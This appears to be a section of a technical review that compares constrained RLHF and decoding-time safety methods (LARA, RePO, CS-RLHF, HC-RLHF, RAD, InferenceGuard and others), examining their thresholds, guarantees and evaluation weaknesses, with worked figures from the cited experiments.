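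Chehade and colleagues don't state which weights they gave MOD, so we can't tell from their results whether SITAlign is a better method or only strikes a different balance between the rewards. MOD's scores can change a lot with the weights. In a test on Alpaca-7B, Shi and colleagues put a weight of 1 on the helpful model and 0 on the safe one, and got scores of 7.28 for helpfulness and −8.26 for harmlessness. With weights of 4 and −3, which push away from the safe model, the scores were 8.68 and −13.78. A developer who needed less harmlessness than MOD provided could have lowered the weight on harmlessness and probably gained some helpfulness.

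SITAlign's threshold applies to each prompt and each token, which no fixed weight can reproduce, so it could be better than MOD at every level of harmlessness. A threshold would also be more convenient if a developer could set it correctly in advance, because MOD's weight takes trial and error. But the requirement in these experiments was a 50 per cent win-tie rate. If the researchers tried several thresholds to find the ones that met this requirement, they could have found a weight for MOD in the same way.

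### What a fair comparison would need

The simplest fair comparison would vary both SITAlign's threshold and MOD's weight, then compare helpfulness at equal levels of harmlessness. Shi and colleagues already report MOD's results for weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If SITAlign were more helpful than MOD at every level of harmlessness that developers care about, it would be the better method.

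The comparison should also give both methods the same amount of computation. For two goals, MOD runs two models once per token, while SITAlign completes the response after every candidate token. The computation SITAlign uses for a 100-token response could instead generate about 500 complete responses, from which a developer could pick the one with the best combined score. The SITAlign experiments don't include this simple alternative.

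Even a matched comparison with MOD wouldn't isolate the effect of the threshold, because SITAlign also uses lookahead and reward models during generation. A better test would run SITAlign twice, once with λ calculated from the threshold and once with λ fixed at a value that gives the same average harmlessness. Any remaining difference would come from adjusting λ to each prompt and token.

GPT-4 helped set the harmlessness threshold and then judged the results. If it overlooks harm in politely worded answers, for example, the threshold will admit those answers and the evaluation will miss the harm. Having people label responses as harmful or harmless would provide an independent check, and the share labelled harmful would measure safety on an absolute scale. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately would also help.

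No other group seems to have published a new test of SITAlign. *Swiss-Knife* (2026), on another method for steering a model while it generates text, retests MOD and gives the competing methods a matched budget of seven samples per step. Its other baselines include best-of-N sampling and ARGS, but not SITAlign.

Experiments with a single reward also suggest that a threshold doesn't always beat maximising. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* compares ways of limiting a reward during decoding. A simple cap reduced reward hacking, but it treated the best responses the same as acceptable ones and sometimes did worse than no cap. A threshold chosen for each prompt to maximise the user's benefit did better than either the cap or a threshold at the average reward. These results don't apply directly to SITAlign, because it doesn't cap its primary reward. But once every candidate is safe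 enough, SITAlign also stops favouring the safer ones.

### LARA: one multiplier for a cost threshold

Chittepu and colleagues provide clearer evidence about tightening a threshold during decoding. Their method, which uses one λ for all prompts, is called Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA). Its best-of-N version works as follows:

1. Generate 20 responses from the reference model to each of 2,000 training prompts, and score them for reward and cost.
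2. Find the λ at which the reweighted responses have an average cost equal to the threshold, by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.
3. Repeat the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of these data, and use the 97.5th percentile of the results as λ.
4. For each new prompt, generate 20 responses and return the one with the highest r − λc, where r is the reward and c the cost.

The third step takes about two minutes. Using a high percentile makes the method more cautious, in case prompts in real use differ from the calibration set.

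A theorem bounds the error in λ without this adjustment, and the bound shrinks as the numbers of prompts and responses grow. But it grows exponentially with the size of the scores relative to β. Suppose rewards and costs run from −1 to 1, λ can be at most 1, and β is 1. With 20 responses per prompt, one term in the bound on the error in average cost is about 345, although that error can't exceed 2. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 240 million responses per prompt. The theorem shows that the estimate becomes accurate with enough prompts and responses, but measured costs are the better guide to whether it works in practice.

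Chittepu and colleagues tested LARA on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, after training both to follow instructions. They set the highest average cost allowed at −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen, because Llama's cost was already low before LARA and Qwen's wasn't. According to the paper, the cost model learned only from rankings, so a cost of zero doesn't separate safe responses from unsafe ones the way it does in Safe RLHF.

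For Llama, they measured the average cost at several thresholds. The last column gives lower and upper limits on the reward lost since the previous row:

| Highest average cost allowed | λ | Average cost | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 or −3 | 0 | −3.50 | |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 | 0 to 0.01 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| −4 | 0.61 | −4.13 | 0.06 to 0.15 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 | 0.15 to 0.41 |
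| −4.5 | 17.37 | −4.52 | 0.24 to 2.48 |
| −5 | no solution | | |

λ and the average cost set limits on the lost reward, by the same argument the worked example used for the loss a threshold causes. LARA's final choice involves no KL penalty, so each unit of cost removed between two rows must lower the reward itself by at least the old λ and at most the new one.

Thresholds of −2 and −3 are slack. Tightening to −4 lowers the average cost by 0.63 and the reward by only 0.08 to 0.22 in total. Beyond −4, the reward falls more for each unit of cost removed. In the final step it falls by between 1.66 and 17.37 per unit, because the method picks almost the lowest-cost response regardless of its reward. The worked example shows the same pattern, with λ rising steeply near the limit of what the policy can reach.

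The useful range spans only about one point of cost. The method can't return a response safer than the safest of its 20 samples, so a developer who needed a lower cost would have to generate more samples or start from a safer model.

LARA met every threshold it could reach, usually by about 0.13. At −3.5, the model met the threshold without any constraint, but LARA still applied a small penalty. The high percentile may explain this, and so may the final choice, since always picking the best response is more extreme than sampling from the policy that step 2 assumes. The excess penalty lowers the reward only slightly at loose thresholds and more at tight ones.

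### How LARA compared with other methods

Chittepu and colleagues compared the Llama versions on 1,024 test prompts, using separate reward and cost models from the Beaver project. Safe RLHF had the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. LARA came closest among the decoding methods and was more helpful than SafeDPO, which trains the model on preference pairs. With λ = 0, LARA's responses were highly harmful. Raising λ from the calibrated 0.6 to 2.0 reduced helpfulness and improved harmlessness only slightly. The experiments included neither SITAlign nor MOD.

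The versions that applied λ at each token did much worse. They were more harmless than the starting model but less helpful. The strongest of them used a model trained to predict the final score from an unfinished response, while ARGS and a related method scored the unfinished response directly. This supports SITAlign's approach of judging a token by how the response might end, but not its use of full completions to do so.

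A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, ranked the methods in broadly the same order but scored LARA's responses almost the same at different values of λ. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge's tendency to rate helpful responses as more harmless. They recommend the Beaver models for measuring the trade-off because GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73 across all the methods, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models.

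That explanation is plausible, but the Beaver models are not fully independent of the method. They come from the same project as the preference data behind LARA's own reward and cost models, so they may share some errors with those models. A difference of half a point in average cost may also be too small for a reader to notice. Human ratings of the responses at λ = 0 and λ = 0.6 would help decide between these explanations.

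SITAlign's evaluation also used a GPT model, GPT-4, to judge both rewards. The secondary win-tie rate rose while helpfulness fell, so GPT-4 must have separated the two qualities to some extent. If it separated them only partly, the win-tie rates could understate the true loss of helpfulness at higher thresholds.

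## Thresholds on more than the average

LARA, like Safe RLHF, limits the average cost, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones. In the three-answer example, a policy met its threshold even though 40 per cent of its answers were harmful. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Their simplest case has two prompts, with response costs of −10 and 5. The average of −2.5 meets a limit of 0, but the second response is still harmful.

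Trained models can also have a low average cost while producing many unsafe responses. When Peng and colleagues applied Safe RLHF to a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, its average cost on test prompts fell to −6.92, yet 23 per cent of its responses had a cost above zero. In another experiment, they started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint didn't make it safer, because the constraint was slack.

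Researchers have tried several stricter requirements. In this table, C is the cost of a response and d is the limit.

| Requirement | Form |
|---|---|
| Limit on the average | E[C] ≤ d |
| Penalty on each violation | subtract λ · max(C − d, 0) for every response |
| Confidence in the average | measured average plus a margin for error ≤ d |
| Control of the distribution | costs no higher than a reference model's at every quantile |
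| Safety of every response | C ≤ d with probability 1 |

### A penalty on each violation

Peng and colleagues' method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), sets d at 0 and maximises

E[R] − λ · E[max(C, 0)] − β · KL.

A cost of −10 now counts as 0, so it can't offset anything. In the two-prompt case, the average violation is 2.5, and it reaches zero only if both responses are safe. Each training step works as follows:

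1. Generate a batch of responses and separate the safe ones (C ≤ 0) from the unsafe ones.
2. For safe responses, train only on the reward.
3. For unsafe responses, train on R − λC, divided by 1 + λ.
4. Raise λ in proportion to the average violation, up to a fixed maximum.

Unlike the multiplier in Safe RLHF, λ never falls, because the average violation can't be negative. For the same reason, no policy can satisfy the constraint with room to spare, so Slater's condition fails. As in the worked example with a threshold of 2, no finite λ eliminates harmful responses entirely. Peng and colleagues prove that their formulation is equivalent to a limit on every response, but only if λ can grow without bound. With a maximum on λ, training makes harmful responses rarer but doesn't rule them out.

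The rectified penalty also changes how the policy treats responses that are already safe. In the three-answer example, an ordinary penalty with λ = 0.77 gives 13 per cent harmful answers and an average helpfulness of 0.74. A rectified penalty with λ = 1.30 gives the same share of harmful answers but an average helpfulness of 0.89, because refusals fall from 39 to 23 per cent. The rectified penalty treats both refusals and careful answers as safe, so it doesn't favour refusals for being even safer, as the ordinary penalty does.

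Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and stepwise alignment. Helpfulness is the change in average reward from the starting model, and a response is safe if its cost is 0 or less.

| Starting model | Method | Helpfulness | Average cost | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | | 6.24 | 44.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% |
| | Stepwise alignment | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% |
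| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | none | | 7.51 | 41.6% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% |
| | Stepwise alignment | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% |

RePO was safer and more helpful than Safe RLHF, so the stricter requirement didn't lower the primary reward in this comparison. One reason may be that the Safe RLHF models were far from their constrained optimum. Their average costs were well below zero, so they had probably given up helpfulness for more harmlessness than their constraint required. A Safe RLHF model with an average cost closer to the limit might have been more helpful than RePO, though also less safe.

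The same reward and cost models that Peng and colleagues used in training also scored these responses. GPT-4 evaluated responses to mostly different prompts. With Alpaca, it rated 72.0 per cent of RePO's responses safe, compared with 51.2 per cent of Safe RLHF's. With Llama, the figures were 68.6 and 45.9 per cent. This supports the ranking of the two methods but suggests that many more responses are harmful than the cost model indicates.

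### A fixed penalty on the average

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, use a penalty that looks similar but works differently. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

E[R] − λ · max(E[C] − d, 0),

with the usual KL penalty. The function max(z, 0), which programmers call ReLU, here applies to the average cost and not to each response. In the two-prompt case with d = 0, the penalty is therefore zero. Pandit and colleagues say explicitly that they enforce safety only on average, because they expect a limit on every response to make training brittle.

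Unlike the secondary term in a weighted sum, this penalty is zero once the average meets the limit, so λ can stay fixed. In the three-answer example with a threshold of 1, every λ above 0.77 gives the same optimal policy, so the developer only has to choose a large enough value.

A theorem in the paper gives a value of λ large enough to keep the violation within ε. The best policy that meets the limit incurs no penalty, so another policy can beat it only by gaining more reward than it loses to the penalty. If rewards run from 0 to R_max, that gain is at most R_max, so the violation is at most R_max/λ, and a λ of at least R_max/ε is sufficient. The theorem allows rewards as low as −R_max, which doubles the possible gain and raises the sufficient value to 2R_max/ε.

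With rewards from 0 to 10, λ would have to be 1,000 to guarantee a violation of at most 0.01. Pandit and colleagues instead chose a moderate λ by testing several values, without using R_max. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't cover the models they trained, unless their λ happened to be large enough.

They also replaced the cost model with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on 2,500 responses with safe or unsafe labels and no rankings. Its scores run from 0 to 1, whereas Safe RLHF's costs have no lower limit. The minimum of 0 limits how far low scores can offset high ones, even under an average constraint. For example, if the average is at most 0.1, no more than 20 per cent of responses can score 0.5 or higher.

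People compared CS-RLHF with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. CS-RLHF won 602 to 503 on helpfulness and 677 to 455 on harmlessness. It was safer without being less helpful, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new penalty and how much from the new cost model.

The cost model may well have mattered more. Safe RLHF's cost model accepted only 94 of 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF model as safe, although human experts confirmed that at least 714 were. In another example, it rejected a response that told the user to call a locksmith. Pandit and colleagues chose test prompts with sensitive words in harmless contexts, so the cost model probably does better on ordinary prompts. Still, a limit of 0 can be much stricter than human judgement on some topics.

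### Confidence that the true average passes

A model can also pass its threshold by luck, because developers measure the average on a limited sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF:

1. Set aside some prompts for a final safety test.
2. Train on the rest, requiring the average cost plus K standard deviations to be at most the limit τ.
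3. Generate responses to the held-out prompts, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost.
4. Return the model if the bound is at most τ. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The final test comes from the Seldonian framework, which *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) applied to machine learning more generally. The user chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability of returning a model whose true average cost is above τ.

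The confidence bound is the sample average plus t · s/√m, where s is the standard deviation, m is the number of test responses and t depends on δ. With 4,000 responses, a standard deviation of 10 and δ = 0.1, the bound is only about 0.2 above the average.

The margin in training is much larger because it also covers the noise in each training batch, and Chittepu and colleagues multiply that part by four. With batches of 64 responses, K would be about 0.69. A model whose costs have a standard deviation of 10 would need an average cost of −6.9 or lower to meet a limit of 0 in training, although an average of −0.2 would be enough to pass the final test.

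This large margin has the useful side effect of discouraging large differences between responses during training. In the two-prompt case, the standard deviation is 7.5, so the training constraint adds 5.2 to the average of −2.5 and the policy fails. The final test discourages such differences much less, because it divides the standard deviation by √m, and the guarantee covers only the average.

If no model passes, the developer may go back to the base model. In the theory, "No Solution Found" is a safe outcome, but the base model could be more harmful than the model that failed. The developer also can't keep retraining and testing on the same held-out prompts until a model passes, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck.

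Chittepu and colleagues ran the method 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with δ = 0.1 and τ = 0. Every model passed the safety test and had a safe average on a larger held-out dataset. These results fit the guarantee, although 30 successes can't exclude a failure rate of up to about 10 per cent. Because every model passed, the experiment never showed the test rejecting a bad model.

On a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, HC-RLHF met progressively tighter limits τ of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. Each limit was tested with only one run. The comparison also leaves out helpfulness, so it doesn't show how much the tighter limits reduced the primary reward.

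In a separate comparison of the Llama models on 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF to Safe RLHF on both goals:

| | HC-RLHF wins | Ties | Safe RLHF wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |

When both models gave safe responses, the reward model also scored HC-RLHF's as more helpful 70 per cent of the time for Llama and 92 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B. A larger margin can't raise the best attainable objective, so the gain probably comes from differences in how well each training run worked or how far each model moved from its reference policy.

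The guarantee applies to the learned cost, and only if future prompts resemble the test prompts. A new kind of jailbreak could invalidate it. The cost model here was also trained only on rankings, so the test can give high confidence that the average score is below zero without showing that a score below zero is low enough.

### Comparing whole distributions

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the new model's costs with a reference model's at every quantile. The 90 per cent quantile, for example, is the cost that only the worst tenth of responses exceed. If every quantile is at least as low as the reference model's, the new model is no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost. This is called first-order stochastic dominance.

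In principle, this lets the developer set the constraint by comparison instead of choosing a number. They don't need to know what a cost of −3 means, only that the new model should be safer than the reference model throughout the distribution. As with a margin over the reference model, the result depends on how safe the reference model was.

The training method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), uses an approximation:

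∫ w(q) · max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

Q(q) is the cost at quantile q, and w sets how much each quantile counts. The developer still has to choose a number, κ, which was 10 in the experiments. The formula also adds up the quantiles that improved and ignores those that got worse, so a model can satisfy it without dominating the reference model.

Suppose the reference model's costs are −4, −2, 2 and 4, each equally common, and the new model's are −44, −2, 2 and 10. With equal weights, the improvement is 40/4 = 10, so the new model passes the RAD constraint even though its highest cost rises from 4 to 10. Its average falls by only 8.5, so it would fail a requirement to lower the average by 10. Any model that met that requirement would also pass the RAD constraint, so the equal-weight version is looser than the average constraint it replaces.

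Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't certify dominance, but say that any quantiles worse than the reference model's typically approach them by the end of training. Giving more weight to the highest costs also helps, because an improvement among the safest responses then counts for little.

The experiments covered seven weightings on Qwen2.5-3B, with three runs of each. Safe RLHF had a limit of −10, which required an equivalent reduction in average cost because the reference model's average was about 0. The cost model classified 55 per cent of the reference model's responses as safe, and 93 per cent of Safe RLHF's. The last column gives wins, ties and losses for harmlessness against Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. These comparisons used HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that were not in the models' training data.

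| Weighting | Safe responses | Helpfulness compared with Safe RLHF | HarmBench: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | similar | 38 / 22 / 40 |
| One chosen quantile (VaR) | 88% | lower | 40 / 29 / 32 |
| Average of the worst responses (CVaR) | 97% | lower | 29 / 47 / 25 |
| Rising in a straight line | 94% | lower | 34 / 37 / 29 |
| Rising as a power | 96% | similar | 30 / 49 / 21 |
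| Rising exponentially | 96% | similar | 28 / 52 / 20 |
| Wang distortion, another risk weighting | 96% | similar | 25 / 50 / 26 |

Five of the seven weightings produced a higher share of safe responses than Safe RLHF, although a gain from 93 to 94 per cent is within the variation between runs. Chittepu and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but the other two weightings, equal and single-quantile, scored below Safe RLHF. These two also varied most between runs, with standard deviations of 5 and 10 percentage points.

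CVaR gave the highest share of safe responses, but it reduced helpfulness. It lowered the worst costs but had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, which is the reverse of safety compensation. The power and exponential weightings look like better compromises here, since they improved safety without a clear loss of helpfulness and had the best balance of wins and losses on HarmBench.

As in HC-RLHF, the cost model apparently learned only from rankings, so the percentages of safe responses depend on a zero point that was never calibrated. The HarmBench results avoid this problem because GPT-4o-mini compared the responses directly. They support the weightings that emphasise high costs, but for several of these weightings, half of the comparisons were ties.

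### Safety of every response

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, aim for a limit that holds for every response with probability 1, which mathematicians call "almost surely". Their method, InferenceGuard, controls how the model generates text without changing its weights.

It gives each response a safety budget d and subtracts the cost of each new piece of text. With a budget of 10, a response that has used 8 can continue only with text whose cost is less than 2. Costs can't be negative in the theory, so safe text never refills the budget. Tracking the remaining budget also solves the warehouse robot's problem, where the threshold applied only to future damage.

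The theory gives an infinite penalty to any response that exceeds its budget. A policy with any chance of exceeding the budget therefore has an infinite expected penalty, so an optimal policy with a finite expected penalty has zero probability of exceeding it. Ji and colleagues prove this result and show that it still holds when the algorithm works with the model's internal representations instead of the text.

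The proof assumes that such a policy exists and that the algorithm finds it. In practice, InferenceGuard searches a limited number of possible continuations:

1. Generate several short continuations of the response.
2. Use a small network, the critic, to predict whether each one will end within budget and how helpful it will be.
3. Give a large penalty to any continuation whose predicted probability of staying within budget is 50 per cent or less.
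4. Keep the best continuations and repeat until the response is complete.

If no continuation is safe, the method samples again, avoiding the tokens it just tried. Step 3 still counts a continuation as safe when its predicted risk of exceeding the cost budget is 40 per cent, so the search is much less strict than the theorem. When the cost model can score unfinished text, a simpler version uses those scores directly.

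Alpaca-7B stayed within a budget of 10 on 91.04 per cent of responses, and Beaver-v3 stayed within it on every response. The Alpaca result shows that a practical search can fall far short of an almost-sure guarantee. Beaver-v3 had already been through three rounds of Safe RLHF, which made 100 per cent much easier to reach.

The other decoding methods in the comparison mostly used a multiplier to penalise cost. Several had reasonable average costs but still exceeded the budget on some responses. They were also too cautious on prompts where the answer was already safe, which lowered their rewards. On Beaver-v3, InferenceGuard had the highest average reward and the highest safety rate, so the stricter limit didn't reduce helpfulness compared with these methods. Measuring the full loss of reward would have required an unconstrained search.

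Even a perfect search would guarantee only that the learned cost stays within budget. If the cost model assigns a low cost to a harmful response, the method can produce that response every time. The budget of 10 also doesn't directly measure harm to the user.

### Meeting the limit throughout training

The methods that retrain the model may still produce unsafe versions during training, which matters if people have to read their responses or if a developer deploys an intermediate version. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) require every policy that runs during training to meet the constraint, although the constraint still applies only to an average.

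Their method starts from a policy that meets the threshold and maximises

E[R] + η · log(margin),

where the margin is the amount by which average harmlessness exceeds the threshold. As the margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, which pushes the policy back. The strength of the push is η divided by the margin, and it acts like a multiplier. If η is 0.01, for example, it is 0.05 at a margin of 0.2 and 0.5 at a margin of 0.02. The policy always stops short of the threshold, so it gives up some reward even at the end of training.

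The true margin is unknown, so the algorithm uses a cautious estimate based on judgements of whether responses are safe. It then limits each update so that the policy can't lose more than half of its margin. It also tests slightly altered policies to determine which changes help, and these must meet the threshold too. Chen and colleagues prove that all of these policies meet the threshold with high probability, given enough judgements and some assumptions about how the policy responds to changes.

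They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and compared it with a primal-dual method, which adjusts λ as Safe RLHF does:

| | Log-barrier method | Primal-dual method |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness at the start | 2.39 | 2.39 |
| Helpfulness at the end | 2.74 | 2.94 |
| Policies below the threshold during training | 0% | 43.5% |
| Smallest margin | +0.025 | −0.51 |

Here the stricter requirement clearly reduced the primary reward. The log-barrier method gained 0.35 points of helpfulness, about 64 per cent of the primal-dual method's gain. If only the final model matters, a developer could run the primal-dual method and pick a version that meets the threshold. Those versions averaged 2.86, still higher than 2.74.

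Unlike the other guarantees, this one doesn't depend on a learned cost model, because the algorithm uses people's judgements directly. But it assumes a known mathematical relationship between those judgements and true harmlessness. In the experiment, the Beaver reward and cost models simulated the judges, so the results don't show how well the method works when real people make mistakes.

The main obstacle is the number of judgements needed. With 256 simulated judges for each question, 300 training steps would use about 157 million judgements for a model with only eight trainable parameters. In theory, halving the allowed error multiplies the leading term in the number of judgements by 256, and another term grows with the fifth power of the number of parameters.
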